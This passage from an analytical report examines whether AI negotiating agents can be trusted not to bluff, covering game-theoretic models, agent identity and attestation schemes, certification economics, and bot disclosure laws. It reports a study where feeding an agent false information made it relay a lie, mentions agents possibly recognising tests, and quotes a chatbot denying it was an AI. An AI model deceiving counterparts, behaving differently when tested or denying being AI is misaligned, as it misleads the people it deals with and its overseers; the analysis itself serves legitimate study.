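Other equilibria remain, including the earlier outcome in the population with 40% conditional cooperators, where 28% of people use restrained agents and nobody refuses anyone. That 28% is twice the tipping point, so if all of them refused unrestrained agents, a selfish person would earn 1.27 by joining them and 0.89 by staying out. But none of them would gain by refusing alone. One in six people with unrestrained agents is a conditional cooperator, who will be honest when he sees a restrained agent. Accepting an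 unrestrained agent therefore gives a person with a restrained agent a one-in-six chance of an outcome worth 6, which is worth 1 on average, while refusing is worth only 0.6.

Someone therefore has to organise refusal. A marketplace could bar unrestrained agents, or a developer could build refusal into every restrained agent it sells, so users don't have to decide case by case.

Refusal can even make the erosion go further. Suppose only 10% of people are conditional cooperators, too few for anyone to adopt restrained agents in the basic model. With refusal, there is an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators use restrained agents and deal only with one another, while selfish people bluff among themselves. Conditional cooperators then earn less money than selfish people (0.84 versus 0.96), so they become rarer still.

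Refusing a deal also depends on having alternatives. A small parts maker with one big customer might lose more by refusing a deal than by accepting a dishonest one. It would then never refuse, and the basic model applies again. The model assumes that someone who refuses gets no other partner, but most real buyers can keep looking, and their search gets easier as restrained agents become more common.

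### Regular customers, slow-changing tastes and self-defence

In Ao and Wu's model, people meet at random and only once. But two firms that trade every month can punish a bluff by cancelling the next order. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate, points out that such punishment works only if the players don't know when they will deal for the last time. Reputation similarly requires that players can see enough of one another's past and are likely to deal again, possibly with other partners. Recognisable restraint should therefore matter most between strangers, such as the buyer and seller of a used sofa. Conditional cooperators who can seek one another out will also be exploited less than if they were matched at random.

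The assumption that preferences follow money is harder to defend. It is fairly plausible for firms that compete for the same customers, since a firm that bluffs its suppliers can undercut the others, but much less plausible for private users. Someone who saves $40 on a sofa by bluffing doesn't make her neighbours more selfish, and they may never hear about it. Even where the assumption holds, people's values may take decades to change, while the agents on sale change every few months.

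Restraint could also decline faster than in the model. Counting b, conditional cooperators in the 40% population get 2.4 with either kind of agent. In money alone, they earn 1.2 with a restrained agent and 1.56 with an unrestrained one, and a firm's accounts show only the money. A manager who judges her restrained agent by its savings, as Terrucha and Köbis's participants seem to have done, might drop it within a quarter even though her values haven't changed.

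The model also treats restraint as unconditional cooperation, which leaves a restrained agent helpless against a bluffer. But a restrained agent can ask for proof. If that raised the payoff for meeting a bluffer from 0 to 0.5, the share of conditional cooperators needed for adoption would fall from 17% to 9%. Selfish people would keep their advantage as long as bluffing a restrained agent had a higher payoff than honesty, and the erosion would continue to the new cutoff.

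Most deals also involve more than one choice. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can stop either agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can measure effort, both may still do the minimum. They prove that agents that give enough weight to each other's welfare can do better than any contract in such cases. They also warn that selfish agents will exploit such agents unless counterparts can verify which agents are cooperative. A counterpart would then have to recognise a general disposition, which is much harder to check than a ban on inventing rival offers.

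### Agents that are honest only with restrained agents

Suppose developers sell a third kind of agent, a conditional one. It is honest with any agent it recognises as restrained or conditional, and it bluffs all others. When two conditional agents meet, each gains 3. When a conditional agent meets an unrestrained one that bluffs, each gains 1.

In a market with only conditional cooperators and bluffers, a selfish person never loses by choosing a conditional cooperator, and she gains an extra 2 whenever it meets another. There is no tipping point, and bluffers can't exploit anyone, so conditional cooperators don't become rarer. A market in which every agent bluffs is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a lone adopter loses nothing and two adopters gain as soon as their agents meet.

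Fully restrained agents upset this arrangement by giving bluffers someone to exploit. If a share c of agents are conditional and a share r are fully restrained, then

a conditional agent earns 1 + 2c + 2r

an unrestrained agent earns 1 + 4r

Conditional agents therefore earn more only while they outnumber fully restrained ones. When no bluffers are left, the two honest kinds earn the same, so users can drift towards the fully restrained kind. Once most agents are fully restrained, bluffing becomes advantageous again.

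*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) found the same weakness in a tournament of nine written strategies. In each round, one player either split 60 units equally with another or kept them all. A language model read both players' strategies and worked out what the first player would do. "Share only with those who would share with me" came first with 59.1 points, while always sharing scored 48.1 and always keeping everything scored 40.4. Players lost little by sharing in this game, since receiving one share made up for giving about five, so conditional strategies may do less well where honesty requires a greater sacrifice.

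Two of the other high-scoring strategies deal with the drift in opposite ways. One also takes from players who share with exploiters, which drives out players who always share. The other protects them by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. When Glass simulated populations that strongly favoured high scorers, about 80% of random starting points led to the first outcome and 20% to the second. A developer could follow the protective rule by having its agents treat any agent that exploits defenceless ones as unrestrained.

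A rule such as "share if they would share with me" also doesn't determine what happens when two players both follow it, because both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with the rule. The language model chose sharing, but the strategies didn't require it.

Conditional agents also have to judge one another correctly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time. If two conditional agents each misjudged the other 12% of the time, independently, at least one would be wrong in nearly a quarter of their deals. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, though a developer that wanted to disguise a bluffing agent would also have better tools.

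Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write programs for a repeated game with the same payoffs as the bluffing example. Programs written under instructions not to deceive or exploit anyone were exploited only moderately. In simulated competition, a population of these programs could sustain itself, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, programs that simply maximised their own score displaced both.

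The effect of conditional agents, which help only cooperators, on human cooperation may depend on how closely people copy high earners. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, simulated people who play a prisoner's dilemma with one another and with AI agents. When people paid little attention to who earned more, agents that helped everyone led to more human cooperation, partly because people imitated them. Conditional agents did better when people copied high earners closely. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that propose how to divide a sum. Firms in a competitive market probably behave more like people who copy high earners closely, which favours conditional agents.

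Such agents would still deceive some people. Someone who bargains without an agent has no recognisable restraint to show, so a conditional agent would be free to lie to her. An agent that stays honest but refuses to deal with unrestrained counterparts wouldn't lie to her, but it might turn her away.

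## Can identity checks and certificates prove that an agent is restrained?

In Ao and Wu's model, each side simply sees whether the other's agent is restrained. A real motor maker sees only messages from a program that describes itself as the pump maker's purchasing agent. Before trusting it, the motor maker might want proof of four things:

- The pump maker really is behind the agent.
- The agent runs on the model and the provider's service that it names.
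- Its rules forbid bluffing.
- Nobody has changed those rules or found a way around them.

Existing tools are fairly good at establishing who is behind an agent, and much weaker at establishing how it will behave.

### Who is behind the agent

Agents from different firms can find each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its provider and what it can do. Anyone can write such a file, so version 1.0 added signed cards. The provider signs the card with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

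Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, but they point out that nothing in the protocol makes a negotiation fair or hard to manipulate. A pump maker could publish a genuine card for an agent that invents rival offers.

Some agents also sign their requests to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does this so that a site can confirm where each request came from. The signature identifies OpenAI's product but not the person using it. For example, someone selling a sofa would know that ChatGPT Agent was asking about it but not who wanted to buy it.

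A marketplace can connect an agent to its principal through delegation, usually with a standard called OAuth. The pump maker's manager logs in and approves a list of actions the agent may take, such as placing orders. The marketplace then issues the agent a token, a digital pass limited to those actions, and can trace what the agent does back to her approval. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists OAuth among the standards under consideration for agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A token shows that the agent may place an order, but it doesn't show whether the agent will lie about a rival offer first.

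Many people skip this step and give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that a business may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Ordinary tokens have a weakness too, because anyone who obtains one can use it. A newer kind works only for someone who also has the right secret key.

Identity checks do not prove that a firm is honest, but penalties depend on them. If a marketplace expels a firm for bluffing, the firm can return the next day under another name unless someone checks who is behind each agent.

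### Which model it runs on

The motor maker would learn something about how an agent is likely to behave from knowing which model it runs on. Albayaydh and Zhao had two language models bid in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid the exact value only once.

An Agent Card could name the model, but the motor maker would have to trust the pump maker's claim. The company that runs the model, which is often not the company that sells the agent, would have to confirm it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that nine let customers choose between models from different providers.

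Knowing which model an agent runs on also does little to separate honest agents from bluffing ones, because so many agents share a few models and two firms can give the same model opposite instructions. The provider's description of the model may be out of date too. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety testing.

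### Which rules it follows, and whether they still hold

The pump maker could send the motor maker a copy of its agent's instructions and still run the agent on different ones.

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID, with information attached such as past incidents and safety certificates. They describe three attacks that an ID system has to prevent. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the counterpart, forge one in a certifier's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. A pump maker could use the third attack to get an honest agent certified and then send a bluffing one to negotiate. To counter this, they suggest tying the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs.

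Secure hardware could go further, through a process called attestation:

1. When the agent starts, a protected chip computes a fingerprint of the software and the fixed instructions it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the machine's owner can't extract.
3. The motor maker compares the fingerprint with that of the version a certifier examined.

If the pump maker changes a single word of the fixed instructions, the fingerprints no longer match. Attestation therefore addresses most directly the worry that a principal will rewrite the rules after certification. But it covers only what the chip has measured. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider has to supply a similar report for the model.

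Products are beginning to include hardware checks, such as the optional hardware monitoring in Nvidia's new safety platform for agents (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). But people will also keep running agents on their own computers, as NIST expects, and many of those computers won't be set up to provide outsiders with proof that an agent is restrained.

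Even perfect attestation would not stop a principal from deceiving others through an agent, because a useful agent has to accept new information from its principal. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents arranged a meeting between a professor and a student. The models refused direct requests to lie, but when a principal falsely told his own agent that the other person's existing appointment had been cancelled, the agent passed this on as fact. The trick worked every time when both agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers had developed it on GPT-5.4 and might have succeeded more often with more tuning.

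The pump maker's manager could do the same by typing "Another supplier has offered us 5% less" into her agent's notes. The agent could repeat this without breaking any of its rules, and its fingerprint would still match.

A marketplace could check the messages instead of the agent. Albayaydh and Zhao built software that sits between two agents and compares each message with the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. Similar software could hold back any message that mentions a rival offer without including a written quote. This would work no matter how the pump maker had altered its agent, but someone would still have to check whether the quote was genuine.

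### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues chose 30 prominent agents and recorded what their developers had documented by the end of 2025.

| What the developers documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can check | 7 |
| Traffic that imitates an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
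| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

These figures come from public documents and emails with developers, not from tests of the agents, so some agents may identify themselves without this being documented. Only four of the developers sent substantive comments. The figures are a year old and predate OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

Developers have reasons to make their agents hard to recognise. A website that recognises an agent can block it, and people who recognise one may exploit it. In Karpus and colleagues' experiment, most people exploited an AI that had trusted them. One company in the index advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, also in the index, because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could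 use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

Official standards are at an early stage. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave out agents from untrusted sources, so a motor maker that wants to check a stranger's purchasing agent would have to wait for a later stage.

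Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a talk scheduled for November. The summary still described the project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. Work on tying an agent's credentials to an individual consumer is also at an early stage. The US government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

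Nearly all of this work concerns who an agent is and what it may access. One public response to NIST, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed that NIST make credentials for safe behaviour part of an agent's identity. A certificate of restraint would need credentials like these.

### How good does a certificate have to be?

Firms already collect certificates for their agents, but mostly for data security and legal compliance. A company can have excellent security and still sell an agent that bluffs. Outside testing can also be hard to interpret. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot hired a firm to try to break into its agent platform but published neither the methods nor the results.

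A certificate of restraint could be useful even if the certifier made mistakes. Suppose again that only 40 firms in 100 are honest, too few for an owner with b = 3, who needs at least a 50% chance that an agent is honest. If a certifier passes all 40 honest agents and wrongly passes 12 of the 60 bluffing ones, the chance that a certified agent is honest is 40/52, or 77%. That is enough for this owner, and also for one with b = 2.5, who needs 67%. The certifier could wrongly pass up to 40 of the bluffing agents before the owner with b = 3 stopped relying on it.

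The calculation assumes that bluffers want certificates no more than honest firms do, but they may well want them more. A certificate that makes counterparts honest raises an honest firm's monetary gain per deal from 1 to 3, but a bluffer's from 1 to 5. A high fee therefore won't keep bluffers out. The certifier has to make certificates harder for them to get or keep.

Testing before certification helps with the first. If a certifier runs 300 trial negotiations and sees no bluff, it can be about 95% confident that the agent bluffs in fewer than 1% of similar negotiations. But later negotiations may not be similar, because the certifier writes the instructions in the trials and the pump maker's manager writes them afterwards. An agent that never bluffs when asked to "buy 200 motors" may bluff when she writes "get 10% off, whatever it takes". An agent might also recognise that it is being tested.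 A certifier could at least require an explicit ban placed after the user's instructions, the arrangement that worked best in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task.

In Ao and Wu's model, counterparts still trust an agent that occasionally breaks its rule, but only because the principal can't control when it does. A manager who knows which wording gets the agent to break the rule can save that wording for her largest orders, and a low average failure rate would then greatly understate the damage.

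### Who pays the certifier?

A certifier that charges the pump maker $20,000 a year loses that income if it fails the pump maker's agent. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone will discover it passed a bluffing agent, it would have to owe more than $200,000 when caught for strictness to be more profitable. Damage to its reputation with other clients might account for part of that sum. Alternatively, a marketplace could charge all its traders a levy, choose the certifier itself and pay the same fee whatever the verdict.

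The fee is also a greater burden on small firms. If mutual honesty is worth $2,000 more per deal than mutual bluffing, a firm needs ten deals a year to recover the cost of a $20,000 certificate. A parts maker with six deals a year would go without one, and counterparts might then treat it as a bluffer. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could also be locked out of services or forced to use a large provider. They suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website security certificates. But checking an agent's conduct is harder to automate than checking who controls a website.

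It might be cheaper for a developer to get one agent certified for all its customers. With 10,000 customers, a $20,000 fee comes to $2 each. But this works only if customers can't change the rules that the certifier examined, and many business agents are designed for customers to configure.

### Spot checks, revocation and deposits

A certifier can also make certificates harder to keep. Suppose an auditor examines one deal in 20, asks for the evidence behind each claim, and always recognises a bluff. A firm caught bluffing loses its certificate for a year. During that year, its counterparts bluff and it earns $1,000 a deal instead of $3,000.

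An owner who cares only about money gains an extra $2,000 each time she bluffs an honest counterpart. On average she will bluff 20 times before the auditor catches her, gaining $40,000. If she makes 50 deals a year, losing the certificate costs her $100,000, so she is better off staying honest. If she makes ten, losing it costs only $20,000, and she will bluff unless she has also put down a deposit of more than $20,000. Revocation alone can therefore deter owners who trade often, but those who trade only occasionally must also put down a deposit, which is another burden on small firms.

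These checks depend on good records. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent keep a signed record of every conversation in a form that reveals later tampering. If the pump maker's agent invents a rival offer in March and the motor maker finds out in June, the pump maker can't deny what its agent wrote. Institutions could then withdraw the agent's access, and the motor maker could use the record to claim compensation.

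Counterparts also have to learn quickly when a certificate is revoked. If a certificate is valid for a year and nobody checks whether it has been revoked, a firm caught in January can keep using it until December. Certificates that expire after a day would limit this. NIST similarly recommends short-lived credentials in place of permanent ones.

### A certified buyer asks for a discount

Suppose both firms have all of these tools, and the pump maker's certified agent is trying to buy motors listed at $60,000. The motor maker's agent runs its checks before it answers.

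| What it wants to know | What it can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the pump maker's agent? | The signed card and the manager's authorisation | That nobody has stolen the keys |
| Which model is it? | The provider's signed confirmation | That the provider describes the model accurately |
| Do its rules forbid bluffing? | The certificate and the fingerprint of the rules | That the certifier was competent and honest |
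| Are the rules still in force? | Today's hardware report and the list of revoked certificates | That the chip is sound and no wording defeats the rules |

All the checks pass. The pump maker's agent then writes that another supplier has offered the same motors for $57,000. The motor maker has good reason to think the agent didn't make this up, but the manager may have. So the motor maker's agent asks to see the quote and checks the other supplier's signature on it. If the quote is genuine, the motor maker can match it. If the pump maker's agent can't produce one, the motor maker can ignore the claim and keep its price at $60,000. It could have handled the claim the same way if the pump maker's agent had no certificate.

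A certificate matters more for claims that no document can support. Suppose the agent writes instead that $57,000 is the most its firm will pay. The motor maker can't check this, so it can rely only on the certificate. An auditor could later compare the claim with the spending limit in the agent's instructions. But a manager who expects an audit can set the limit at $57,000 and raise it to $60,000 only if the motor maker refuses.

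## Do bot disclosure laws supply the assurance?

Unlike certification, legal requirements also apply to firms that would not volunteer. The clearest such requirement for AI agents so far is the bot disclosure law, which makes firms tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Disclosure is a form of restraint because a firm whose bot passes for a person may win customers from a rival that discloses its own.

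### What disclosure costs

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, measured the loss in a field experiment. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the bot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. By these figures, a disclosed bot sold about a fifth less than an inexperienced worker.

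Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and bought less, because they thought it knew less than a person and had less empathy. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar penalty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a learning algorithm. About half were told the truth about their partner, and the rest were told the opposite. Overall, people cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%), mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether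 or not it was one. This penalty was enough to cancel the bots' advantage, and it lasted throughout the game. Another 190 participants were advised to treat the bot like a human because people who did so were better off, but the advice made no difference.

Both experiments took place before most people had used a modern chatbot, and newer ones have found smaller effects. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced the response rate by about 11%.

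*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that labeling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

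Disclosure therefore seems to hurt firms less when people have already guessed that they are dealing with AI. It may still hurt them more on the phone, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a person. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, reported that callers abandon about 4% of calls with human agents and nearly 25% with disclosed AI. But this compares disclosed AI with people, so it doesn't show how many callers would have hung up on undisclosed AI.

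### Two kinds of lost sale

Suppose two firms sell home insulation by phone, using AI callers that sound human, in a town where 200 households are ready to buy. Eighty don't care whether a caller is a bot. Another 70 prefer a person but will buy from a bot if every caller is one. The remaining 50 will never knowingly buy from a bot. Both firms call every household, and households that see no difference between the firms split evenly. Each table cell lists the first firm's sales first.

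| Sales | Second firm discloses | Second firm hides its bot |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm discloses** | 75, 75 | 40, 160 |
| **First firm hides its bot** | 160, 40 | 100, 100 |

If only one firm discloses its bot, it makes 40 sales instead of 100. If a law makes both firms disclose, each makes 75. The law recovers 35 of the 60 lost sales. Those 35 are the relative cost of disclosure, because they had gone to the rival only because its bot sounded human. The other 25 are an absolute cost, because these households don't want to buy from a bot whatever the other firm does, and will go without insulation or find a firm that employs people.

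In this example, each firm sells more when both hide their bots (100) than when both disclose (75), so the firms are in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Neither would want assurance that the other will disclose, and both would oppose the law.

The firms' interests change if hidden bots make people distrust every caller. Suppose 40% of each group of households stop answering sales calls as long as either firm hides its bot. If both hide their bots, each sells 60, compared with 75 if both disclose. If only one hides its bot, it sells 96 and the other sells 24. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would now gain from a law, but neither would disclose just because it believed the other's promise to do so. That assurance would be enough only for an owner who values mutual openness more than the profit on 21 extra sales.

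The 79.7% drop in Luo and colleagues' experiment may include both kinds of cost. They attribute the drop to customers thinking less of bots, which suggests that much of it was absolute. The penalty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was entirely absolute, because participants had no undisclosed rival to switch to.

There is also some evidence that many customers dislike bots only mildly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only a minority of those would wait more than five minutes. Most of these consumers may therefore be more like the 70 households that would accept a bot than the 50 that never would.

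A field experiment could measure the two costs separately by randomly assigning towns to have one firm disclose, every firm disclose, or none disclose. The extra sales a disclosing firm made when the others also disclosed would show how much of the lost sales a law could recover.

### What the laws require

California's 2018 law applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with people in the state. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, makes it illegal to win a sale or influence a vote by misleading someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message. A prosecutor has to show that the deception was intentional, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

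The law names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. *Disclosure requirements*, an online compliance guide, reports that violations fall under California's general unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. An early draft would have given firms more information about how well others were complying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) says the draft would have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly to those reports, and report regularly to the state's Attorney General. The final law placed no such duty on platforms.

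A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove intent. Bots that could pass for human would have had to identify themselves as bots in their first message and answer truthfully if asked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) reports that public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held it back that August. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bots* (2025) had listed unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts.

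Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, puts the duty to disclose on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A firm therefore can't limit customers' negative reaction by delaying disclosure until late in the call, as Luo and colleagues did in their experiment.

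The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national regulators do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible in some cases, such as when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

An amending law dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) did not delay this duty. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the extra time applied only to machine-readable marks on generated content. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

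California's newest law, AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). These businesses must not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. If a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

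| Law | Who must comply | When the duty applies | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Anyone using a bot online with people in California | When the bot's user intends to mislead people to win a sale or vote | The law names no one | None of its own |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | Unless the use of AI is obvious | Mainly national regulators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
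| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | When a customer is likely to take the bot for a person | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

Other US states have similar rules. Aissist, a company that sells customer service AI, lists Maine and Utah as states where a chatbot may not pose as human if customers could be misled. California has a separate law for companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains that users harmed by a violation of that law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on a prosecutor choosing to act.

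Two US senators have proposed making call centres disclose immediately whether an agent is AI. Congress could also weaken the minimum disclosure requirements by overriding state laws with a looser national law.

### Can a firm count on its rivals to comply?

Disclosure is a promising subject for a law in one respect, because firms can check whether their rivals comply. An insulation seller can phone a rival and ask whether the voice is a machine, whereas a motor maker's competitors can't see whether its agent lied to a supplier. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models admit to being AI, with 7,000 text conversations and 42,000 spoken ones. Regulators could put the same questions, on a similarly large scale, to chatbots that firms already use.

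Such tests can catch a bot that contradicts its label. In WIRED's tests, which the Senate committee's 2025 analysis quotes, a Meta chatbot based on a chef carried a notice that its messages came from AI. When asked whether it was an AI, it answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!", which AB 410 would have prohibited.

Whether rivals comply also depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose a large retailer can earn an extra $1 million a year by hiding its chatbots. AB 1609 doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court treats the whole year as one first violation, the retailer pays at most $5,000, which is too little to deter it. If the court counts each misled customer separately, 1,000 customers could cost the retailer nearly $10 million, and a chance of prosecution just over one in ten would deter it. In the EU, the maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million, which would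 deter it from hiding chatbots to gain €1 million if the chance of paying that fine were above one in 15. However, regulators can impose much smaller fines, and competitors don't yet know how strict they will be.

Another advantage of the EU law is that one provider may supply thousands of firms. Zeeg's *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026), posted the day after Article 50 took effect, announced that the company's new phone agents would begin with a message telling callers they were speaking with AI. A small firm that buys one will comply by default. But the firm can edit the message, so a rival can't be certain it is still there.

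The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it. A provider that takes this seriously might lock the disclosure message or check the calls. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

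AB 1609's revenue threshold leaves out many competitors. A retailer with $600 million in revenue must disclose its chatbot, while one with $400 million falls only under the older law, which requires proof of intent. If customers dislike bots, the larger retailer may still lose sales to the smaller one by disclosing its chatbot.

Even where most firms comply, users and other firms may not believe it. Aissist cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said that their AI discloses itself, but only 22% of consumers said that it does. The brands may be exaggerating, or their disclosures may be easy to miss. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly 98% of the people who saw only the prominent AI label remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label reported remembering one, so customers' memories are a poor measure of compliance. Published results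 from test calls would give firms a better basis for deciding whether to trust their rivals.

On balance, the EU's rule offers the best assurance of the three, because it covers large and small providers and carries a serious penalty. The 2018 California law offers little, since a firm can't easily tell whether a rival that discloses nothing has broken it. AB 1609 offers some assurance among the largest businesses, though the amount depends on how courts count violations.

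### Cost, free speech and useful deception

Most cost objections to AB 1609 concern its requirement for human support. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned of significant operational costs that could raise prices and worsen service. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that an earlier version, which allowed only five minutes to reach a person, was too rigid. A law that required only disclosure would avoid these costs.

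The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) points out that displaying a banner or adding an opening sentence is cheap. Ensuring that a chatbot never denies being one is harder, because firms have to test how it responds to people who try to trick it. The committee thought automated testing could keep that affordable. The expense would still be a greater burden for a small firm building its own chatbot than for a company with millions of customers.

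The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410, arguing that a disclosure duty on all bots, including harmless ones, serves no significant public interest and violates the First Amendment. Some bots, such as those that deliver answers a person wrote in advance, are a way for that person to speak.

The Assembly committee replied that modern AI generates text its programmers didn't choose, so the text is less connected to any person's speech. A disclosure rule also leaves a bot free to discuss any topic, and courts often uphold such rules. The committee's amendments narrowed the bill to autonomous bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which met part of the objection.

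But courts don't uphold every disclosure rule. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* describes a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked key parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content. The court treated the reports as compelled non-commercial speech and applied its strictest test. A rule limited to bots that sell things would probably hold up better in court than AB 410, which covered bots used for any purpose.

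A third objection is that people can benefit from not knowing they are dealing with a bot. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, participants cooperated more with bots they took for humans, and those who cooperated more tended to earn more. The researchers suggest that people might accept some deception in return for better results, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen to prevent bias. A bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to the policy in advance. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher quoted in Nature Middle East (2019), would prefer people to have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause harm.

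Participants in the same experiment also cooperated less with a human when they wrongly believed that the human was a bot. If bots are free to pass as people, anyone who phones a stranger could be suspected of being a bot and get less cooperation, even if they call from a firm that has never used bots.

### What disclosure leaves untouched

The two firms from the bluffing example would get almost nothing from these laws. The EU duty doesn't apply to communication between machines, and AB 1609 exempts business-to-business lines. The pump maker and the motor maker already know they are dealing with agents, but each wants to know whether the other's agent is lying.

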